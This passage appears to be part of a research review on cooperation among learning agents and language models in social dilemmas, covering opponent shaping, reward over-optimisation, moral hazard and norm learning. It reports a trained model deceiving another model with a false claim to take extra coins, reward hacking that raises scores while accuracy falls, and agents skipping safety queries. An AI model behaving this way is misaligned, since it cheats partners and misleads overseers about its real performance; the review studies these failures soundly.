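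Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether reward training produces cooperation under favourable conditions. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, the agents remembered the last round, and play began as if both had just cooperated. The available policies included grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The agents cooperated reliably only when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was so low that cooperating was the better move in each individual round, so the game was no longer a dilemma. The paper describes constant defection as often having the larger basin of attraction, meaning that training ends there from more starting points.

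Some learning algorithms do reach cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents trained against themselves can learn to cooperate using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run return of each action. Agents without memory, however, have no stable cooperative policy. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners without memory still cooperated much of the time, switching between cooperation and defection. They could not have been retaliating, because they had no record of what their partner had done. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that agents have learnt to reciprocate.

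### Language models turn greedy

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness and trust, which might steer them away from constant defection. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and the actions renamed A and B. In another, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Both can see whether each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each of them. The fairest way for both to gain is for each to take the items it values more.

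The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each round, the agents receive private rock, paper or scissors hands. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other agent values each at 1. Each agent sends one message and then claims some coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, its partner gets 100. The hands even out over time, so two agents that do this average 50 each. But if the agent with the losing hand also claims all ten coins, it gets five coins, worth 5 to it, and its partner loses 50. If both agents always claim everything, they average 27.5 each. If the game never ended, permanent punishment would deter greedy claims at any discount factor above about 0.18, because an agent that made one would gain 5 once and then lose 22.5 per round on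 average.

Naive training produced greedy play in all three games, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even though the researchers used a discount factor of 0.9 in the first two games and 0.96 in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially did better than greedy play would, but they lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. A fixed length of ten rounds weakens any threat near the end, but the researchers report no difference when they trained on games of random length.

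Training on the sum of both agents' rewards prevented defection but left the agents open to exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6. The cooperative agents would have done better by claiming everything every time.

Larger models were vulnerable too. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize its own reward from collecting coins, with no training to deceive. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to take more than its share, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this claim. A similar experiment with GPT-5 nano, run only once, showed the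 same pattern. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both used low reasoning effort, and they might have caught the false claim with more deliberation.

### Training that anticipates the partner's learning

Naive training goes wrong partly because each agent treats its partner as fixed. Opponent shaping instead takes account of how an agent's actions change what its partner will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method, LOLA. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the numbers that determine two agents' policies and $V^1$ for agent 1's expected return. A naive learner raises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. A LOLA agent raises its return after the partner's next update, which is approximately

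$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change the partner would make to increase its own return, with step size $\eta$, and the gradient beside it measures how that change would affect agent 1. Agent 1 cannot set $\theta^2$, but it can act so that cooperating is the next step that most increases the partner's return.

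Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The share of agents playing tit-for-tat was 21% among naive learners and 81% among LOLA agents.

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when both agents use LOLA, and that they can then behave "arrogantly", each trying to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can even push agents away from policies that were already stable. It also needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and doubling the number of parameters roughly quadruples the computation, so it can't be used on large language models.

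Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper form. They proved that LOLA's extra term amounts, under certain conditions, to multiplying the two agents' advantages. An advantage $A$ measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

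$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k.$$

The first term is agent 1's own advantage, as before. The sum measures how well the interaction has recently gone for agent 1, with older rounds counting for less. $A^2_t$ is how good the current action is for the partner, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term.

Under this formula, boat 1 learns to help boat 2 after a good round and to hurt it after a bad one. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the last round gave boat 1 an advantage of 2, so the sum is 1.8. Boat 1 now gives up a fishing spot, which has an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for boat 2. The formula gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.8 = 2.24$, so training makes boat 1 more likely to give up the spot. If the last round had given boat 1 an advantage of −2, the result would be −4.24, and training would make boat 1 less likely to give it up.

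The formula assumes that the more return a partner expects from an action, the more often it chooses that action. If boat 2 did something that helped boat 1, boat 1 can encourage boat 2 to do it again by making sure that boat 2 does well afterwards.

During training, the formula needs the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards. A simulator can supply them, but rival boat owners would have to share their figures or estimate each other's. Once trained, the agent no longer needs this information. The formula can also backfire if $\beta$ is too large. The product of two negative advantages is positive, so agents can raise the extra term by both doing badly.

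*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adapted the method to Qwen2.5-7B. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 when playing each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers changed only $\beta$, setting it to zero. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
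| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Cooperator against greedy agent** | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment against greedy agent** | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment against cooperator** | 134.0 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents did much better with each other than greedy agents did with each other, and greedy partners gained little from them. A new agent trained on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because acting greedily did not increase its reward. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

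The method was less reliable than it looks from the averages. Two of the eight training runs in each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. All three runs with Olmo 3, another model family, broke down into malformed text under the settings used for Qwen. The researchers tested only two-player games, although Duque and colleagues had earlier applied the method with small networks to Commons Harvest. There, five copies of their best agent played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63 per agent, on a scale where random play scores 0. No other method averaged more than 0.94.

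### A norm or a profitable strategy?

Agents trained this way appear to follow a norm of reciprocity, but they are still trained to maximize their own return. Foerster and colleagues write that LOLA agents cooperate "out of self-interest" and describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

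*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the same pressure can arise without any special formula. The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own rewards. Half the games were against another learner and half were against partners with fixed, randomly chosen strategies. The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they defected if they trained only against other learners or if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing. Naive training therefore need not end in defection if the partners are varied and each agent has to work out what its partner is like.

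Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that faces many strategies learns to adapt to its partner during the game. A second agent can exploit this by cooperating just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the first, while keeping the larger share. The researchers first trained such an extortioner against a frozen adaptive agent. When they trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both mostly cooperated.

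Unconditional cooperators never retaliate, so pairing agents with them tests whether the agents exploit a partner when there is no risk. The Advantage Alignment agents earned more than the cooperators in both negotiation games, but the averages include the two failed runs. If those runs played like ordinary greedy agents, the other six would average about 43 in Trust-and-Split, against 44 for the cooperators, so the failed runs could explain the whole gap there. In Split No-Comm, the other six would still lead by about 131 to 114, so the successful agents seem to have taken somewhat more than their cooperating partners, at least in that game.

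According to Bicchieri, people who follow a norm respond both to what others do and to what others think they ought to do. Opponent shaping gives agents a version of the first response only. If the fish in the bay belonged to villagers who had no boats and could not retaliate, a boat trained to maximise its own catch would have no reason to spare the fish, however well it reciprocated with other boats. Opponent shaping thus supplies a profitable strategy that can help protect a norm from exploitation. This is still valuable, since people also rely partly on retaliation to maintain their norms. The method works with whatever reward each agent has, so researchers could apply it to a reward model that counts the villagers' interests, but these experiments used only the games' own payoffs.

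### Higher scores and worse behaviour

Agents trained with a reward model fitted to comparisons can also fail by maximising a score that no longer measures what people wanted. Suppose the boats initially spare the bay in 49% of seasons, raid it in 49%, and anchor side by side at its edge, catching nothing, in the other 2%. People value these behaviours at 3, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but has hardly any comparisons that involve anchoring. In its data, boats that stay close together outside the bay are usually behaving well, so it scores anchoring at 5.

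Reward training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy multiplies each behaviour's probability under that policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the behaviour's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| | Before training | Strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spare the bay** | 49% | 70% | 31% |
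| **Raid the bay** | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| **Anchor and catch nothing** | 2% | 21% | 69% |
| **Average learned score** | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| **Average true value** | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

A little training helps because it mostly replaces raiding with sparing the bay, but further training keeps raising the learned score while the true value falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a poor output that makes up 2% of the original behaviour earns the highest learned reward.

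Such gaps are more likely with several agents, because judges can see every agent's usual behaviour and still miss the combinations. If each boat anchors independently in 10% of the recorded clips, two boats do so together in 1% of them and all four in only 0.01%, or about one clip in 10,000. Training can then make that combination routine. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a single language model, optimisation changes which responses the model produces and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. When several agents learn at once, each one's changes also alter the situations the others face.

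The best-known evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained language models on a learned reward and tracked quality with a second, "gold" reward. The learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the gold reward was a synthetic model, so the result does not directly measure what people would have thought of the models' outputs.

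In a newer example, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on an imperfect reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The experiment involved only one model, but a team of agents could similarly learn to display the signs of cooperation without cooperating.

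Errors in a reward can lead to defection or exploitation when they favour such behaviour and training can reach it. Other errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that adding a constant to every score makes the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the best-scoring answer is still the best one. Collecting new comparisons as the agents change can correct some of the harmful errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also reports over-optimisation in DPO, so doing without a separate reward model does not prevent it.

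### Effort that nobody sees

Judges who see only a team's results may also reward teams whose members have stopped doing useful work. Economists call this moral hazard. An effort can benefit the team more than it burdens the member who makes it, yet still leave that member worse off if their share of the benefit is too small. Such a member understands the situation and gains by doing nothing, unlike the idle boat in a team task.

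*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this problem with a game. Each agent must choose an option in its own case, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by making a query that carries a penalty and requires giving up a small reward. That agent can then post a warning. In one version, the team's success is worth 1 in total, and the penalty and lost reward add up to 0.45. Querying leaves the team better off by 0.55, but the agent that queries loses 0.15 if it receives only 30% of the benefit.

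Some recent models followed this private calculation closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always queried when doing so slightly raised its own payoff and never when doing so slightly lowered it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 98% and 46% of the cases where querying lowered their own payoff, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and said they were prioritizing keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. A model's earlier training can therefore outweigh the incentive in a particular game, at least without further training on that game.

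Malenfant then optimised the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, by letting it review its own attempts and their scores. Its team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it made a query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the unsafe option always looked most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without asking anyone. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

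A handwritten formula produced the score in this experiment, but people comparing only final results would have preferred the same team. The agents' compliance was superficial, because they had learnt to produce safe outcomes in familiar cases but not to check for one another. Malenfant's remedy scores agents on pairs of cases that look identical but hide different dangers, so a guess based on appearances fails in one of them. It also rewards queries for what they contribute rather than how many there are. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 then kept querying, warning each other and choosing safely whichever option was unsafe, while smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received. People making comparisons could apply the same idea if the clips showed who had checked and included cases where guessing fails.

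## Do preference-trained language models keep cooperating over repeated play?

Developers fine-tune most language models on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, not on social dilemmas, and may then deploy them alongside other agents for hundreds of rounds. A preference for one helpful answer over another gives the model no information about how to treat a partner that failed to cooperate thirty rounds earlier.

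### One model at three stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how this general training affects cooperation. The study used seven families of open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The first copy had only been pretrained, and the second had also gone through SFT. The third had gone through a further stage, which was DPO in four families, RLHF in two, and another form of reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics.

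Copies of the same model then played one another for 200 rounds in each of seven games. The games included contributing to a shared pool, limiting what each player took from a common resource, and volunteering for a job that only one player had to do. The instructions gave a 99% chance of another round and told the model to aim for long-run points. Before each choice, the prompt showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the prompt showed forty rounds instead of two, averaged over the six games that offered two choices.

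| Stage | Average change | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining only** | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| **After SFT** | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| **After preference or reward optimisation** | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

SFT accounts for 6.9 of the 9.8 extra points of decline. The later stage, learning from comparisons, added 2.8 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. On average, it was not the main cause of the added decline.

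But the families differed considerably. In OLMo, the decline shrank from 13.5 points to 8.9 after DPO, while in Tülu it grew from 6.0 to 12.9. In Nemotron, RLHF added more to the decline than SFT had (8.8 points against 4.9). InternLM2 was the only family whose pretrained copy lost more with the longer record (7.6 points) than its later copies did (fewer than 3).

Liu and colleagues also tested four later stages of Nemotron's training, which its developers had released. With forty rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate was 54% after pretraining and 39% after RLHF. It rose to 56% after reinforcement learning on instruction following, and stayed between 54% and 58% through later training on mathematics, programming and software repair. The longer record lowered cooperation by about 20 points after RLHF but only about 10 after the final stage, compared with 6 for the pretrained model.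 A later stage of training can therefore restore much of the cooperation that an earlier one removed, even if it wasn't designed to.

### More cooperative, or just indifferent?

In the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute to a pool. Suppose there are three players, and each receives 0.6 for every unit contributed. If all three contribute, they earn 1.8 each, and if nobody does, they earn 1 each. A player who keeps the unit while the other two contribute earns 2.2. The lower the return, the more a player gives up by contributing. The table gives the percentage of choices that were contributions, with forty rounds visible.

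| Return to each player per unit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining only** | 59.8 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| **After SFT** | 43.2 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| **After preference or reward optimisation** | 42.2 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 31.4 |

The pretrained models paid most often at every return, and their groups earned more points on average. But they hardly responded to the payoffs. When the return falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the private cost of paying triples from 0.2 to 0.6, yet the pretrained models' payment rate fell by less than 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the later copies.

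The results for individual model families suggest why. Three of the pretrained models paid more than 98% of the time at every return, and a fourth, the one behind Zephyr, paid about 48% of the time at every return. A fixed habit of picking one option would produce the first pattern, and tossing a coin would produce the second. Neither would change much as the record of past rounds grew longer. Some of the damage that later training appears to do may therefore come from models starting to respond to the game.

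The traveler's dilemma supports the same conclusion. Two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower claim, except that the lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. In one version, two claims of 9 earn 9 each, but a player who claims 8 against a 9 gets 9.7 and leaves the other with 6.3. Each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so self-interested players lower their claims to the minimum of 2. On a scale from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 100 for the highest, the pretrained models averaged about 40, the SFT models 67, and the models after the later stage between 60 and 63. Training after pretraining therefore made the models more cooperative on average, although Nemotron's claims fell from about 58 to 25. The pretrained SmolLM2 claimed close to the minimum, so goodwill doesn't easily explain why it chose the cooperative action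 at least 99% of the time in five other games, whatever the payoffs.

Pretrained models did respond to payoffs in the volunteer game, where everyone benefits if at least one player does the job and each volunteer bears the full cost. Their rate fell from 81% to 70% as the cost rose, with most of the drop coming from OLMo. In this game a lower rate can also be better. Suppose the benefit is 4 for each of three players and volunteering costs 3.5. If each player volunteers independently 70% of the time, the average payoff is

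$$4\,(1 - 0.3^3) - 3.5 \times 0.7 \approx 1.44.$$

At 34%, the rate after the later stage, the figure is 1.66 because fewer players duplicate an expensive job. A judge who counted cooperative acts would still prefer the first group.

### The same past for every model

When copies of a model play one another, a small difference in behaviour can grow, because a model that withholds slightly more after a disappointing outcome gives its partners more such outcomes to respond to. To separate a model's choices from the history it creates, Liu and colleagues gave different models identical records of past play and asked each for one decision.

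In the first test, the records followed scripts, such as everybody or nobody cooperating. The instructions said either that this was the final round or that another was 99% likely and the aim was long-run points. A player who cooperates for the sake of future rounds should cooperate more under the second version. That version raised restraint in the common-resource game by 15 points on average, but it lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma by 13 and barely changed public-goods contributions, which were 73% instead of 74%.

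The second test used saved records of real public goods games and compared decisions made with the record shown to decisions made with it hidden. The table gives the change in contributions, in percentage points, when the record was shown.

| Instructions | After SFT | After preference or reward optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Another round is likely** | −16.3 | −22.0 |
| **This is the final round** | −15.7 | −12.0 |

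In a final round, keeping the unit earns more whatever happened before, so an agent maximizing only its own points would ignore the record. The models still contributed less after seeing it. They seem to have reacted to others' earlier behavior, much as people do, without calculating what a reaction could still achieve. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may explain part of the change. The difference between the two stages is uncertain because the families varied so much.

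Single decisions were a misleading guide to how the later stage affected repeated play. In one-off public goods games with no history, models contributed 8.6 points more after that stage than after SFT, but in repeated play they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer game, they volunteered 2.7 points more in single decisions but 7.3 points less in repeated play, and the difference fell in all seven families. People comparing the models' single choices could easily have preferred the one that volunteered less over 200 rounds.

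### How a long record keeps a quarrel going

A longer record can hurt cooperation because it is more likely to include a mistake. Suppose two boats each raid the spawning bay by mistake in 1% of rounds. The last two rounds then contain a raid about 4% of the time, and the last forty about 55% of the time. A boat that retaliates for any raid in its log will be fairly peaceful with a short log but nearly always in a dispute with a long one, since each retaliation adds another raid to the log.

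*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, also documented this effect. Seven finished models, several of them much larger than those in the later study, played four games for up to 500 rounds. As the visible record grew from two rounds to eighty, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% to 21% in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in that game but dropped from 75% to 4% in the public goods game. Some of the 18 declines were slight, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in a trust game. With no record at all, models usually cooperated less, and most hardly cooperated in the public goods and trust games.

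In the trust game, the researchers then showed the models eighty rounds of history as before, but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history had caused the drop in cooperation more than its length had.

Asking models to write out their reasoning generally made the decline steeper. With eighty rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100% of the time when it gave only a decision. That is an extreme case, because for each model Liu and colleagues picked the game where reasoning did the most harm. They suggest that written reasoning gives models more room to list past defections, which make retaliation easier to justify.

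Cooperation increased when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a different kind of reasoning, using written examples from public goods games that focused on long-term benefits. With eighty rounds visible, the model's contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in two games absent from the training examples, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning rather than their choices, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learnt to think ahead or just to cooperate with anyone. Copies of the tuned model played only each other, so distinguishing these explanations would require testing it against a partner that kept defecting.

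### When a partner alters the suggestion

An agent that works with others through conversation often has no direct control over what happens. It makes a suggestion, and its partners may follow, misread or ignore it. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, explain why DPO takes no account of this. Write $\pi^I(a' \mid s)$ for the chance that the agent suggests $a'$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$ for the chance that its partners turn that suggestion into $a$. The chance that $a$ actually happens is

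$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\, \pi^C(a \mid s, a').$$

DPO leads to a policy that suggests action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of $a$ if it happens exactly as suggested. This formula does not include the partners' behavior, $\pi^C$.

Suppose a program advises a skipper. "Fish along the edge of the bay" is worth 10 if the skipper follows it exactly, but half the time the boat strays into the bay, which is worth 0, so the suggestion is worth 5 on average. "Fish in open water" is worth 8, and the skipper always follows it. With $\beta = 1$, a policy based on the values 10 and 8 recommends the edge of the bay 88% of the time.

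Comparisons can provide some of the missing information if the judges see what partners did with each suggestion. In the training data that Nath and colleagues used, GPT-4o played the partners and scored suggestions by how much they helped the group. The warning therefore matters most when an agent meets partners who alter its suggestions in ways absent from the training data.

One of the two tasks was a logic puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Copies of GPT-4o-mini made up the group, and a Llama model with eight billion parameters prompted them to rethink doubtful assumptions. In a second condition, the researchers told the group to acknowledge the Llama model's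 suggestions but not use them. The scores are percentages, and partial credit counts each kind of card the group handled correctly.

| Training of the adviser | Correct, normal group | Correct, group disregards advice | Partial credit, normal group | Partial credit, group disregards advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 35.5 | 28.3 | 80.6 | 70.2 |
| **DPO** | 41.8 | 42.8 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| **FAAF** | 48.5 | 52.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |

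FAAF learns from each comparison twice, once with a description of the group's current disagreement and once without it. It did best in both conditions. The evidence against DPO is weaker than the theorem might suggest. When groups disregarded the DPO adviser's advice, their partial credit fell, but they found the full answer at least as often. Like DPO's formula, FAAF's has no term for how partners alter suggestions, so its lead may come from better identifying what the group disagrees about.

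In the second task, groups worked out the weights of five blocks and were scored on the facts they agreed on, with a deduction for errors. Normal groups scored slightly higher with DPO than with FAAF (4.9 against 4.6), but groups told to disregard advice scored higher with FAAF (7.8 against 5.3). The second result is hard to interpret because it is odd for an adviser to help more when groups are told not to use its suggestions.

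Both were team tasks, in which partners changed suggestions because they misunderstood them or were instructed to, never for their own gain. In a social dilemma, if one agent proposes "let's each take a little", its partner may treat the proposal as a chance to take everything.

### Does training models to reason make them free-ride?

Training after pretraining also produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four of them with similar models that answer more directly. Each model played a one-round public goods game 100 times. The game had four players, and every contribution was doubled and divided equally among them, so a contributor got back half of its own contribution.

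| Models compared | Contributed, direct answer | Contributed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on** | 99 | 93 |

The large drops occurred in a single-round game, where a contribution cannot encourage future cooperation. A model that calculates its own payoff correctly will keep its money unless it also values the others' payoffs. The paired models may also differ in ways other than reasoning. Claude is the closest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and its drop of six points could be due to chance.

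Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. Their rates then moved closer together, and the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50%. The researchers had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models had less reason to build a reputation than in the games with a stated 99% chance of another round.

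*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a less regular pattern. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game in which they could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. An agent counted as a free rider in a round if it contributed 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens. The free-rider rate was 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, but zero for all four models without reasoning training. For the later o3-mini, it was 7% at low reasoning effort, zero at medium and 30% at high, so free riding did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. Even at medium effort, o3-mini contributed only 11 tokens on average, while those four models contributed 14 to 19.

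The reasoning models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and other evidence is mixed. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) found in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents, and began defecting against opponents that defected. But their comparison with people had ten participants, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the models adapt faster than people do. In *COOPSHIFT*, Nemotron cooperated about as much after training on mathematics and programming, which also rewards correct reasoning, as it had before.

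Reasoning may mainly help a model find the choice that serves the goals it learned from its other training. That would explain why, in Malenfant's warning game, Claude Fable 5 nearly always checked for danger, though this put it at a disadvantage, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

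## Can agents learn and enforce norms through each other's reactions?

An agent that pursues its own goals well will cooperate if the agents around it make cooperation worthwhile. Designers therefore don't have to encode the whole norm in a trained reward. Agents can learn what a group accepts from how its members react to one another, and the same reactions can penalize agents that break the norm.

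Suppose a skipper raids the spawning bay and the others sound their horns. The raider suffers if he dislikes the noise or if the others stop helping him. Every skipper within earshot also learns that this fleet disapproves of raiding. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses this effect on the audience, which includes anyone who only hears about the sanction later.

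### Predicting what the group will punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn a norm from one another's reactions. The agents can't see one another's rewards or policies, but they can all see every sanction. An agent sanctions another by hitting it with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points from its score. When an agent has another in range, the researchers count firing as disapproval and not firing as approval.

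Their design, the classifier norm model, works as follows:

1. Each agent collects examples of what a possible punisher saw and whether it fired.
2. A neural network learns from these examples to predict the probability $p$ that the group would punish what the agent now sees. Its loss is $-\ln p$ if the punisher fired and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it didn't.
3. The agent earns a bonus for punishing when $p$ is at least 0.5 and pays a penalty for punishing when $p$ is lower.
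4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the game's own reward plus this bonus or penalty.

The loss is the same kind that trains a reward model, but the labels come from the agents' own conduct instead of human judges. The bonus doesn't favour any particular behaviour. The agents learn to punish whatever the group punishes, and they comply because being punished lowers their reward.

The first test was a game in which sixteen agents grow berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. Replanting also takes time away from eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others. The second was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

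In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished and why.

When each agent learnt only from the sanctions it witnessed, the group did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with public sanctions. The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed time, because otherwise the group's return rose early and then fell. They suspect that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves. A frozen classifier avoids this, but it can't adapt if the norm changes later. All the agents trained together from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how a newcomer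 would fare.

### Inferring a rule from what others give up

Oldenburg and Tan designed agents that can join an existing group. A newcomer assumes that everyone follows the same norms and works out what they are from what people do. Each candidate norm $\nu$ is an explicit rule, either a prohibition or an obligation such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% polluted, clean it within 20 steps". After seeing an agent take action $a$ in situation $s$, the newcomer updates its belief in each norm separately by Bayes' rule:

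$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P(\nu)}{\pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P(\nu) + \pi(a \mid s, \text{no }\nu)\,(1 - P(\nu))}.$$

The probability $\pi$ of an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value to the agent, including any penalty for breaking the norm.

Suppose a new boat assigns a 5% probability to the norm "stay out of the bay". Fishing in the bay is worth 1 more than fishing outside it, but breaking the norm would subtract 4 from that value. If there is no norm, a boat stays out with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 0.27. If there is a norm, fishing in the bay is worth 3 less than fishing outside it, so a boat stays out with probability $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95. Each time the new boat sees another boat stay out, it therefore multiplies its odds in favour of the norm by about 3.5.

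| Boats seen staying out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the norm** | 5% | 16% | 40% | 70% | 89% | 97% |

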